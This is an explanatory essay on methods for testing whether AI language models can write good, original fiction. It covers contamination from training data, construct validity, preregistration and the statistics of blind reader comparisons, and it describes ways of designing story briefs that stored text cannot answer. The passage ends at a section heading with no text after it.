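# How to test whether an AI system can write original fiction

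## What is being tested and why it is difficult

Tests of machine-written fiction try to establish whether an AI system can write good, original stories at any length from a page to a novel. The systems tested are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Readers already rate their short stories about as highly as those of ordinary human writers. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) had people rate 100 stories by users of the website Reddit and 100 by five models, without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale, the human stories averaged 3.16 for creativity and the machine stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The readers also found the machine stories slightly more authentic.

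Reddit posts are a modest bar compared with published novels. A deeper problem is that such ratings cover only the story on the page, so they don't show whether the model invented it or reassembled it from books in its training data.

### How a language model writes a story

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers feed it an enormous quantity of writing, the training data, and set it one exercise over and over: given the words so far, predict the next one. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which may be a whole word or a piece of one.) After each attempt the training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, so that the word that really came next becomes more probable. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, write the quantity that training drives down as

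L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over every position in the text. The less probable the model made each actual word, the larger L becomes. A model can lower L by picking up grammar, by picking up how detective stories tend to end, or by memorising the page. Nothing in the formula separates these.

Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. They also reward it for outputs that people prefer or, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, for outputs that are factually correct, a method suited to mathematics and computer code.

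A model writes a story in response to a brief, the instruction that tells a human or machine writer what story to write. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the story ends. The model doesn't look anything up in its training data as it writes. It has only what its weights absorbed from books during training, which is sometimes enough for verbatim recall, the reproduction of a passage word for word.

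A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that people can compare models on one scale. MMLU, one of the best known, has thousands of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. It is easy to score because every question comes with its correct answer.

### New, valuable, and new to whom

Psychologists mostly agree on what creativity is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), the standard definition calls a product creative if it is both new and valuable. The value condition excludes what Kant called "original nonsense", such as a string of random letters that may be new but isn't worth reading. Some philosophers reject this condition because an ingenious instrument of torture could be creative without being valuable, but a test of *good* fiction has to require value anyway. Kim and Runco's *Quantifying the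 Standard Definition of Creativity* points out that the definition, though widely accepted, is not easy to turn into a scoring rule.

"New" can also mean two things. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden separated ideas that are new to the person who has them (psychological creativity) from ideas that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had before (historical creativity). Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden argues in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that the girl's remark is still imaginative, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies her distinction to Newton, whose calculus was creative even if Leibniz had developed it first without his knowing.

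The girl's claim to originality depends entirely on her not having read the play. We can seldom defend a language model's work on the same grounds. If an image or a plot is in the model's training data, it isn't new to the world, and we can't tell whether it is new to the model. Boden allows one exception even for the girl, since an adult might have discussed the subject with her and mentioned some of the key ideas. A detailed brief can also supply key ideas to a model, and then whoever wrote the brief deserves part of the credit.

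Wide reading does not disqualify a system from being original. Boden counts unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one form of creativity, and she holds that making them requires a rich store of knowledge. A computer can easily keep pairing ideas indefinitely, but it is hard for it to find a pair whose connection somebody would care about.

### Fiction has no answer key

Original fiction is difficult to test because a story prompt has no single correct answer to grade against. If a model is asked to multiply 17 by 24, a grader can check whether it answered 408. But suppose it is asked for a story about a lighthouse keeper who receives her own obituary in the post. She might burn it, or correct the grammar and send it back, and either story could be excellent or dreadful.

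Boden doubted that anybody could list all the meanings of "valuable". Aesthetic values are hard to put into words, change over time and differ between groups within a single culture. She added that radically new work can be so shocking that even fellow artists fail to see what is good about it. This makes originality hard to test, because first judgments may be least reliable for the most original stories.

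Unlike a mathematics test, a test of fiction has no answer key, so it has to rely on someone's judgement, and the result depends on whose. Tutone and colleagues also had a language model score their 200 stories. It gave every machine story a perfect 5 for originality, while the human stories averaged 4.68. Human readers had rated the two groups about equally, at 3.18 and 3.13. The team used only one judge model, and others may favour machine stories less.

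### The training data hold a large part of published fiction

Court records give the clearest view of what one developer collected. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in a suit that three authors brought against Anthropic, the maker of Claude. His *Order on Fair Use* describes a central library of copied books from which the company selected sets for training its models. The law firm Goodwin (2025) summarises the sources as seven million unauthorised copies and millions of printed books that the company bought, scanned and threw away. According to the order, as quoted by the Authors Guild, Anthropic aimed to build a library of "all the books in the world". Other developers probably want large collections of books too, since Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies increasingly look beyond the open internet for well-written material.

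These figures count books of every kind, not just novels, and the company trained on only selections from the library, so they don't prove that any particular novel was in the training data. Without a list of that data, a tester can only safely assume that any published novel may be in it, along with its reviews and plot summaries.

Suppose a model answers the lighthouse brief with a twist that delights everyone on the panel, but the twist comes from a 1974 paperback that sold six hundred copies. Every reader would sincerely call the story original, because they have read less than the model was trained on and don't recognize the twist.

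### A published test becomes a target

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers typically alternate between further training and testing until the results satisfy them. Public leaderboards give them a commercial reason to care about particular tests. The risk is training to the test, which means making any choice that raises the score on a known test more than it raises the ability the test is meant to measure. A team does this to a small degree, without cheating, when it keeps whichever version of its model scores best on a well-known benchmark.

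If a benchmark has a hundred briefs and a judge that reads one story at a time and favors quiet endings by the sea, a model can earn a hundred good marks by ending every story that way. Only someone who read all the stories together would notice the repetition. Researchers call this tendency to give much the same output every time mode collapse. In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, the essayist Gwern complained that the benchmarks of 2024 neither measured nor penalized mode collapse because they considered each sample in isolation, and that developers chasing popularity scores therefore had no reason to fix it. The same incentive remains in any test that scores stories one at a time.

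### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items, their answers or similar text, so that a good score may reflect recall. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students who both score 92% in an exam, one by working through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key. Telling the two cases apart is even harder with a model, because outsiders generally cannot inspect its training data.

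*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) describes several ways test material gets into training data. When developers scrape the web in bulk, they collect test files from public repositories, along with blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that paraphrase the questions. Fine-tuning sets may contain exercises that closely resemble the test, intentionally or not. Some practitioners also add test items on purpose to rank higher on a leaderboard. A search for exact matches can find the copied files, but it misses paraphrases and near-equivalents, which are called soft contamination.

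All this seems to inflate scores, by amounts that vary a lot from model to model. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite an experiment with GSM8K, a public set of mathematics problems, in which some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on a new set built to resemble it. Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found that, for 13.8% of them, the results reproduced much of the wording along with the right answer. They then reworded 100 questions to refer to the key subjects indirectly, and the average accuracy of six models dropped by seven percentage points. GPT-4o lost nothing, while two other models lost almost fifteen points. Indirect wording may also make a question harder, so the drop may not be entirely due to lost recall.

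### What leaks when the test is a story

A mathematics question is contaminated if it was in the model's training data along with its answer, say 408. The model can then output 408 from memory and be marked correct, which doesn't show that it can multiply. A tester can at least check for this by changing the numbers and seeing whether accuracy falls.

Leaks can help a model on a fiction test even though a story brief has no correct answer to repeat. If earlier writers have answered the brief in public, the model can reuse their plots and the phrases that readers praised. Published scoring guides and examples of winning entries also reveal the judge's preferences. This may be the most useful leak to a developer, because it helps with every brief in the test, including ones nobody has seen. Tutone and colleagues found that their automatic judge's creativity scores followed elaboration, the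 amount of detail in a story, more closely than any other quality they measured, and were unrelated to surprise. Anyone who knew that could raise a model's scores by training it to add detail, without seeing any of the test briefs.

Keeping the briefs secret does not solve this. Angulo and colleagues argue that a private test set prevents only the most direct kind of leak, that of the items themselves. It does not help when the material behind the items is public, and the material behind a story brief is more or less all of literature. It also does not help when the items are new but follow a pattern that appears thousands of times in the model's training data. They write that such leaks change what a score measures without leaving any sign that it is inflated.

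Earlier access to a text counts as contamination only when it lets a system reach its score without using the ability the test claims to measure. Novelists learn from reading other novels, and this isn't considered cheating. Similarly, a model that has been trained on ten thousand ghost stories and writes a new one is using the ability being tested. A model that copies its ghost from a published story is not, but the two stories may get the same score.

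### Four ways of measuring

Researchers can use four kinds of measurement. Overlap measures search a large body of existing text for sequences of words that also occur in the story. Variety measures compare many outputs from the same model to see whether it keeps telling the same story. Human readers rate stories or choose between them, preferably without knowing who wrote each one. Automatic judges are language models that do the same task faster.

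These instruments give conflicting results. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several automatic measures on the same texts and found that one often gave a higher score to the set that another scored lower. An overlap measure called the Creativity Index separated 150 human-written narratives from 150 machine-written ones, with average scores of 0.72 and 0.53. But the team had labelled all the human narratives creative and all the machine ones uncreative, so this result shows only that the index could tell human writing from machine writing. Tutone and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.07 between the same index and readers' ratings of creativity. Heavy overlap with existing text can expose copied wording, but a high score for original wording barely predicts whether readers will find a story creative.

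## Writing down the claim and the evidence that would settle it

Before choosing between these instruments, a tester has to decide which claim to check. "AI can write fiction" is too vague to test. A reader who has seen one superb machine-written story may agree with it, and so may a parent whose chatbot writes passable bedtime stories every night, but they believe different things, and disproving each belief would take different evidence.

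### Six claims in one sentence

The sentence can mean at least six things. For each meaning, the table lists evidence that would support it and the weaker evidence people tend to offer instead.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system has written a good story | One good story and a record of how the system produced it | A good story of uncertain authorship |
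| It writes good stories reliably | A random sample of its stories, failures included | A selection of its best work |
| Its stories are as good as those of a named group of writers | Blind comparisons with that group's stories for the same briefs | High ratings for the AI stories alone |
| Its stories are original | Searches for earlier versions, and comparisons across many outputs | Readers who find the stories fresh |
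| It can write a whole novel | Complete novels and readers who finish them | A good opening chapter |
| It does any of these without human steering | A full record of prompts, choices and edits | The publisher's word |

One documented success proves that a system has written a good story, however many bad ones came before it, but it is poor evidence of how good the next one will be. If each story a model writes has a 1% chance of being excellent, someone who generates 300 stories has a 95% chance of getting at least one that is (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If they publish only that one, readers will think far too highly of the model.

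Some people already publish at about that volume. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, mention an author using the name "Coral Hart" who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels in a single year under 21 pen names. The books sold about 50,000 copies in total, or roughly 250 each on average. Even if one of them were wonderful, we still wouldn't know whether the others were any good.

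A claim that a system reliably writes good stories has to be tested on a sample. The tester first sets a standard for "good", perhaps that four out of five readers would recommend the story to a friend. They then draw briefs at random from a defined pool, have the system write one story for each, and count every result, including refusals and stories that stop mid-sentence. If 60 stories out of 60 meet the standard, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, because the upper limit with no failures is roughly 3 divided by the number of stories.

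"As good as human writers" means little until someone specifies which writers. They could be the Reddit users from the first section, or expert writers, as in published blind reading studies such as *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). Working conditions matter too, since a novelist rushing out 1,000 words in an afternoon for a small fee is a weaker opponent than one with a month and a reason to care. A system that beats the group's average may also still lose to its best writer, which is a serious shortcoming because people mostly read the best fiction.

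A single earlier version of the plot can refute a claim of originality, but no search can fully establish one, because the source may be a book that nobody has scanned, such as a forgotten 1974 paperback. A tester can honestly claim only that specified searches of specified collections found no close match.

A hundred good short stories aren't evidence that a system can write a good novel, because a short story can succeed without the long-range planning that holds a reader's interest for 300 pages. Human steering can affect every other claim in the table. Someone who supplies the plot, throws away nine drafts and rewrites the ending has done a good part of the work, so the tester needs records of what people did.

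A claim worth testing ends up much longer than the slogan it started as, because it has to be specific enough that two people who disagree about it can agree on how to find out who is right. Here is an invented example: "Given a brief of under 100 words and no other human input, this version of the model writes 1,500-word stories that general readers prefer to those of creative-writing graduates more than half the time." General readers are educated people without training in creative writing, and expert readers are people with that training.

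### Construct validity

A tester can word a claim precisely and still run a test of something else. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is named for. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure traits, such as personality, that they couldn't observe directly. The ability to write original fiction can't be observed directly either, so testers have to infer it from particular stories.

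Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, split a benchmark into four parts to look for the weak one. The parts are the phenomenon that the benchmark's makers want to measure, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim that somebody makes from the score. With GSM8K, the set of mathematics problems from the first section, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

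A fiction test might define the phenomenon as the ability to write original fiction, the task as writing 500-word stories, and the metric as how much readers say they enjoyed them. A high score supports the claim that people enjoy the model's 500-word stories. It doesn't by itself show that the model can write original fiction, because enjoyment may have nothing to do with originality, and 500-word stories may have little in common with the fiction people usually read.

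Psychologists use several kinds of validity to check such steps. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, so a test made up entirely of ghost stories would have little. A test has ecological validity if it resembles real settings, and a paid volunteer who rates twelve stories in an hour isn't much like someone who picks up a novel on holiday. It has predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance, for example if the models that do well on short stories are also the ones whose novels readers finish.

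Convergent validity means that a test's scores agree with other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity means that they don't depend on things the test isn't supposed to measure. Two results from the first section raise doubts about validity. The Creativity Index barely tracked readers' ratings, so either at least one of the two is a poor measure of creativity or they measure different kinds of creativity. The automatic judge's creativity scores rose with the amount of detail in a story, which is a failure of discriminant validity unless detail and creativity are the same thing, and that is doubtful.

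Benchmark makers often skip these checks. From 46,114 articles at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, Bean and colleagues selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the articles using the same set of questions. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of its subject. Most (78.2%) defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

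Standard benchmark methods also suit fiction badly. Of the benchmarks, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which needs an answer key, and only 13.0% used human ratings. Someone building a fiction test therefore can't borrow much from standard practice, and has to do more work on validity than most people who build benchmarks for easier subjects have done.

The review covered conference papers and left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Its exact percentages are approximate, because when a second expert re-examined 46 randomly chosen papers, the agreement score was 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A benchmark that lacks a justification may also still be valid. Still, the review shows that a benchmark's name is weak evidence of what it measures, even in a paper from a leading conference.

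The team recommends stating what doesn't count when people disagree about a definition. For example, repeating memorised answers isn't reasoning. A fiction test can likewise state that retelling a stored plot isn't invention. The team also advises benchmark makers to measure the components of an ability separately. The standard definition of creativity has two parts, newness and value, so a fiction test should report a score for each. A combined score could be the same for a dull but novel story and a well-written copy.

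### Why one failure is weak evidence

One bad story from a chatbot is very weak evidence that AI can't write, though people often draw that conclusion from it. The evidence is weak partly because a capable model can fail by bad luck. If a model writes a good story on one attempt in five, a single attempt fails 80% of the time, compared with 100% for a model that can never write one. A bad story is therefore only 1.25 times as probable if the model is incapable, which should hardly change anyone's mind. Ten independent failures in a row are about nine times as probable if the model is incapable, which is worth taking seriously.

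Ten attempts with the same bad prompt aren't independent. Bean and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to minor variations in wording, and that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required output formats that can themselves be difficult for models. A demand for exactly 1,000 words in numbered paragraphs may spoil a story that the model would otherwise have told well. Bean and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Phuong and colleagues repeated the trials and found that the models could do the tasks but usually didn't, because the highest scores came from outputs they rarely produced.

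The tools a model has also affect how well it writes. Novelists keep notes, reread their drafts and throw chapters away. A model that has to produce a finished story in one pass can't do any of that, and it might do much better with a file for notes and permission to revise. Sometimes a story lacks an ending only because the software capped the length of the output.

A report of failure is nearly worthless unless it gives the model's version, the date, the full prompt and the settings, because nobody can repeat the test without them. A product's name doesn't identify the model, since companies update the models behind a product without changing its name, and the free version of a chatbot may run a smaller model than the paid one. The date matters because a bad story from 2024 shows almost nothing about what the best systems of December 2026 can write.

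A sceptic can fairly object that, by this reasoning, no failure would ever count against a model, since there is always another prompt to try. A tester can deal with this by limiting the search. Nobody can prove that a model can't write a good ghost story, but a tester can establish that three experienced people failed to get one from it, given a week each and any tools they liked. Including a control task that the model is known to handle, such as summarising a ghost story, also helps. If the model fails that too, something is probably wrong with the set-up.

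When the claim is about reliability, failures still count, because the tester is measuring how often ordinary prompts produce bad stories. Anyone who discards a bad story because a better prompt exists is now defending the easier claim that the model can sometimes write a good one.

### Three public criteria

Several people have tried to say in public what would count as success. Their wording deserves the same scrutiny as a tester's own.

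The best-known milestone is probably writing a bestseller. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible. One task was to produce a novel or short story "good enough" for the *New York Times* best-seller list. About 250 people gave estimates for each task, and in the combined forecast this one had at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

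Opinion had changed quickly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, in which respondents put the even-odds date at 2034. Among respondents asked for a year, the date for a bestseller was about six years earlier in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey than in their 2022 survey (95% interval 2.4 to 9.7 years). No other task's date moved earlier by as much, and the average shift across the 32 tasks in both surveys was one year.

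These forecasts come from people who know AI research, and there is no reason to think they know publishing. The bigger problem is that nobody can check the milestone by reading the bestseller list, because "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to. The milestone could therefore be reached even if no such book exists.

As of December 2026, the closest evidence is a study of self-published genre novels on Amazon. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran AI-text detection on the full text of 14,419 novels and matched the results to sales. Books with more than 25% detected AI text made up 20% of the sample but only 12.1% of sales. A few still did very well, and the highest earner brought in $643,000 on 80,431 sales. But the *Times* list is weekly, and total sales don't show how many copies sold in the best week, so we can't tell from this figure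 whether the book met the milestone, even on a literal reading.

The figure also doesn't measure what the AI contributed. A book counts in the top group if software attributes just over a quarter of its text to AI, so a person could have written almost three quarters of it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cautions that the attribution is uncertain because the accuracy of detectors varies sharply with how the text was produced. None of the 14,419 books disclosed whether it contained AI text, so the software's results could not be checked against disclosures.

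The milestone's wording also doesn't rule out human help. Grace and colleagues added "without more input from humans" to several tasks that were new in 2023, such as building a payment website, but the older bestseller item has no such condition. Nor does it require originality, whereas the item on high-school history essays requires the essay to pass plagiarism detectors. "Good enough" to reach the list is also an odd standard, because fame and marketing sell books, and a mediocre AI-written novel could make the list with a celebrity's name on it.

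A bet between Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, sets a higher standard. They listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If AI systems can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. One task is to write "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction" with "little or no human involvement".

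The bet is still open, with about a year to go. Its terms deal sensibly with some of the problems above. They limit human involvement and suggest a budget of about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. They also allow for the possibility that a system could do a task nobody has tried it on. The two men will agree on a panel of judges, who may consult anyone they like and take months to decide.

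The judges have no definition of "Pulitzer-caliber", which could mean as good as the winners or as good as the weakest finalist of the past fifty years. Prize juries disagree about such things even with the books in front of them. The terms also don't specify how many books a system must write, whether the judges will read them blind, or what happens if the novels are superb but the non-fiction is dull. And because Brundage needs only eight of the ten tasks, either he or Marcus could win whether or not a system writes a good novel.

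This kind of bundling has already caused confusion elsewhere. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes Pulitzer Prize-worthy novels, develops new cures for cancer and outcompetes every software engineer. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. The institute corrected its wording, but the corrected result still doesn't show how likely the experts think the novels are on their own.

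Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, in 2001 in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. They were dissatisfied with the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's, because it encourages programmers to try to fool those people. As meghan elizabeth explains on Slashdot in *The Lovelace Test Is Better Than the Turing Test At Detecting AI*, a machine taking the Lovelace test must originate something, such as a novel, that its designers didn't engineer it to produce. The result can't be a hardware fluke, and the designers must be unable to explain how their code led to it.

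The test gives no usable verdict on today's language models because its conditions can be read in two ways. Engineers can describe how a model was trained, but they generally can't trace why it chose a particular plot detail. If that gap is enough to pass, models pass routinely, whether their stories are good or bad. On a stricter reading they never pass, because their developers built them to produce text, which includes stories.

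The condition about explanation has a worse flaw for testing fiction, because it measures what the designers know, which has little to do with whether the story is new or any good. A model could pass by copying its twist from the forgotten paperback if its engineers didn't know the book was in the training data, since they then couldn't explain the twist. And if a later team worked out exactly how a model composes its stories, the same stories would no longer pass.

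In New Scientist's *How Creative Is Your Computer?* (2014), Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech agreed that the Turing test is too easy and that creativity should be the benchmark instead. He had developed a revised test called Lovelace 2.0. His view seems right, but a tester who uses this benchmark still has to specify whose stories the machine must match and who will judge whether it does.

### Preregistration

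After writing down the claim, the tester should fix the rest of the plan before seeing any results. Preregistration means depositing a dated plan somewhere that the tester can't quietly edit later. It guards against changing the analysis after the results arrive, when even an honest tester can drop the horror briefs, count only expert readers, or look at "style" instead of "overall quality", and each choice will seem reasonable.

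These choices raise the chance of a false finding. Suppose the AI stories and the human stories are equally good, and the tester can analyse the data in 20 independent ways, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't there. The chance that at least one analysis shows a difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real analyses of the same data overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still far above 5%.

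For a fiction test, the plan should at least settle these points:

- the exact claim, and the result that would count against it
- the model's version, settings and tools, and how many drafts it may write
- who chooses between drafts, if anybody does
- how the tester will draw the briefs, and how many
- who the human writers are, and what time and pay they get
- who the readers are, and the exact question they will answer
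- what happens to ties, refusals and unfinished stories
- the statistical analysis, and the date or number of judgements at which the test stops

The stopping point is easy to overlook. If a tester checks the score every evening and stops the first time the AI is clearly ahead, random variation alone will eventually produce that result.

A tester who preregisters a plan can still report unexpected findings, such as readers hating every story told in the second person, as long as they label these as something they noticed afterwards. Preregistration also doesn't make a bad test good. Counting adjectives doesn't measure originality, even if the tester preregisters the plan and reports the result honestly.

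### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. A tester commissions one human story and one AI story for each of 60 briefs. For each pair, 15 general readers say which story they prefer, without knowing which one the AI wrote, and no reader sees more than one pair. Readers pick the AI story in 486 of the 900 comparisons. This share, 54%, is the win rate.

It looks like a narrow victory. To see whether it could be luck, the tester works out a 95% interval, a range from a method that captures the true win rate 95% of the time. With a win rate p and n independent judgements, the usual approximation is

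p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Putting in 0.54 and 900 gives an interval of 50.7% to 57.3%. The whole interval is above 50%, so the tester appears to have shown that readers prefer the AI stories.

The 900 judgements aren't independent, because they come from only 60 pairs of stories. If the human writer wrote an unusually weak story for brief 17, most of that brief's 15 readers will pick the AI story for the same reason. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with a within-brief correlation, ρ, which is 0 if readers of the same pair agree no more than readers of different pairs, and 1 if all readers of a pair always agree.

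The design effect shows how much clustering inflates the variance of the result. When every brief has m readers, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose ρ is 0.15, a modest amount of agreement. With 15 readers, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.15 = 3.1. Dividing 900 by 3.1 gives an effective sample of about 290 independent judgements. The interval widens to 48.3% to 59.7%, which includes 50%, so the tester can't claim that readers prefer the AI stories.

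With these numbers, any within-brief correlation above about 0.04 brings the lower end of the interval below 50%, so even slight agreement among readers of the same two stories would leave that claim unsupported. A tester who treats every judgement as independent is assuming that these readers barely agree, and if that were true there would be little point in asking them.

Adding readers won't fix the problem either, because the effective sample approaches 60 / 0.15 = 400 as the number of readers per brief grows, and never exceeds it. Adding briefs helps far more. The next table shows the same 900 judgements spread over different numbers of briefs, with the win rate kept at 54% and the correlation at 0.15.

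| Briefs | Readers per brief | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 3.1 | 290 | 48.3–59.7% |
| 180 | 5 | 1.6 | 563 | 49.9–58.1% |
| 300 | 3 | 1.3 | 692 | 50.3–57.7% |
| 900 | 1 | 1.0 | 900 | 50.7–57.3% |

Adding briefs is expensive because each one needs another human story, and good writers charge more than readers do. A tester may also be tempted to save money by having the same people read many pairs. This creates a second kind of clustering, by reader, because someone who dislikes the AI's style will vote against it every time. The analysis then has to allow for both kinds.

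The original 60 briefs can still support a weaker claim, that the AI stories are not much worse than the human ones. To test it, the tester has to specify how much worse is acceptable, which is called the non-inferiority margin. If the margin is five percentage points below parity, the claim passes when the whole interval lies above 45%. The interval starts at 48.3%, so this claim passes, but the claim that the AI stories are better does not. The weaker claim would still pass with any within-brief correlation up to about 0.47.

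The preregistered plan has to state the margin. Otherwise, a tester who has already seen the 48.3% could choose a two-point margin, which seems strict, knowing that the system will pass. The tester should also have a reason for the number. Under a five-point margin, a system is good enough if readers choose its story 45 times in 100, which may suit a magazine that wants cheap filler but won't suit a prize jury.

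Passing this test doesn't show that the two groups are equal. Showing equality to within five points would require the whole interval to fall between 45% and 55%, and this one extends to 59.7%. The same caution applies to the near-identical creativity ratings that Tutone and colleagues found for Reddit users and language models. A difference small enough to be chance is compatible with equality or with a modest lead for either side, and only an interval and a margin can show how large a lead the data rule out.

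## Setting a writing task that stored text cannot answer

Ideally, no story in the training data already fits the tester's brief. "Write a ghost story" is a bad brief because a model could lightly rewrite any of several thousand ghost stories. Using a brief from a published benchmark is also risky because the model may have trained on it.

Testers have four main ways to write a fresher task. They can combine things that nobody has combined before, draw the ingredients at random, use events from after the model's training, or use an author's unpublished work. Each method makes it very unlikely that the model has stored a finished answer, but still leaves it other ways to avoid inventing anything.

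### An improbable combination

In an early example, *A Confederacy of Models*, Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023) asked models for an epic account of a one-on-one fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, written in the style of John Kennedy Toole. Reilly is the hero of Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. They invented the prompt for the test and didn't post it anywhere before the models had answered it. Reilly appears in only one book and doesn't seem to have attracted fan fiction, so the models had little text about him to reuse, and almost certainly none in which he fights a pterodactyl.

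Twelve models, all available by April 2023, wrote five stories each. Five creative-writing students wrote one each, without seeing the machine stories. Ten students then rated the 65 stories blind, with two ratings per story, on ten criteria worth ten points each. Half the criteria covered general craft, such as readability, plot and originality. The others covered the demands of this brief: Toole's style, the epic genre, a credible fight, the two characters and dark humour. (The acknowledgements thank only ten volunteers for both writing and grading, so some of the writers probably rated stories too.)

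GPT-4 scored 80.2 out of 100, Claude 74.4, the students 70.1 and the weakest model 32.1. The students scored highest for originality, with 8.0 against GPT-4's 7.6, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. More than half of GPT-4's overall lead over the students came from two criteria, the epic genre (8.1 against 4.9) and the fight (8.5 against 6.3). The result might have been much closer if the brief had asked for a quiet quarrel over dinner.

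Those models are now obsolete, and one brief with five human writers could never have settled much, so the reasoning behind the brief now matters more than the scores. *The Unlikely Duel* (Gómez-Rodríguez, 2024) describes the brief as a way to force the models to be creative instead of reusing existing stories. A brief can't ensure that, because a model trained on the novel and on thousands of fights with monsters can imitate Reilly's pompous complaints and replace the dragon with a pterodactyl.

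An improbable combination can also be used as a test only once. The researchers published all 65 stories with their ratings, which was good scientific practice, but any later model may have trained on them.

### Randomly drawn elements

A tester who needs hundreds of improbable briefs can generate them with software. Suppose each brief has ten slots, such as a character, an object, a setting and a motive, and the software fills each slot from a list of 50 options. That gives 50¹⁰, or about 9.8 × 10¹⁶, possible briefs. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes a similar method in Mazur's story-writing benchmark, which requires ten elements in each story.

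With that many combinations, a model has almost certainly never seen a particular brief before, but it may have trained on many stories that share some of the brief's elements. If a developer trained a model on a million stories written to briefs from the same lists, each of a new brief's ten elements would appear in about 20,000 of them, and about 30 of the million stories would share at least four elements with the new brief.

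The system can also ignore the combination and use a stock plot. If the draw produces a beekeeper, a cracked violin, a drained reservoir and a tone of regret, the beekeeper might find his late wife's violin in the mud, play it badly and forgive himself. The story includes every element, but hardly a sentence would have to change if the violin were a sextant.

Adding requirements to a writing task makes it harder for a model to reuse stored stories. *CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark based on this idea: many stored stories contain a dragon, but far fewer contain a dragon, a love affair and the sea. It uses GPT-4 to write up to 39 constraints for each story idea and compares how models perform with 7, 15, 23, 31 and 39 of them. A model that relies more on stored stories should get worse faster as constraints are added. Between 7 and 39 constraints, the probability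 of satisfying a given constraint fell by about 35% for LLaMA-2 7B and about 20% for Gemma-7B, two small models of the time.

The team found three loopholes and changed the task to address each one. In early trials ChatGPT tended to write fantasy, where anything can happen and almost any constraint is easy to meet, so they restricted the ideas to realistic fiction. When GPT-4 turned an existing story into constraints sentence by sentence, a writer could turn them back into the story, so they asked for constraints that covered several sentences and didn't follow the story's order. A model could also copy the constraints into its text with a few words between them, so they had each model revise a plain story that GPT-4 had written without seeing the constraints. This closed the last loophole, but the models were now editing an existing story, while the benchmark was supposed to measure their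 own creativity.

A more basic problem with adding constraints is that a good novelist would probably write a worse story under them too. The stories were about 500 words long, which leaves roughly 13 words for each of 39 constraints. Without human writers working from the same briefs, nobody can tell how much of a model's decline comes from a lack of stored material and how much from the difficulty of meeting so many constraints at once. The size of the decline can also mislead by itself, since a model that wrote equally bad stories with 7 and 39 constraints would show no decline. Atmakuru and colleagues therefore also scored the quality of the stories at each level.

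### Events from after the training cutoff

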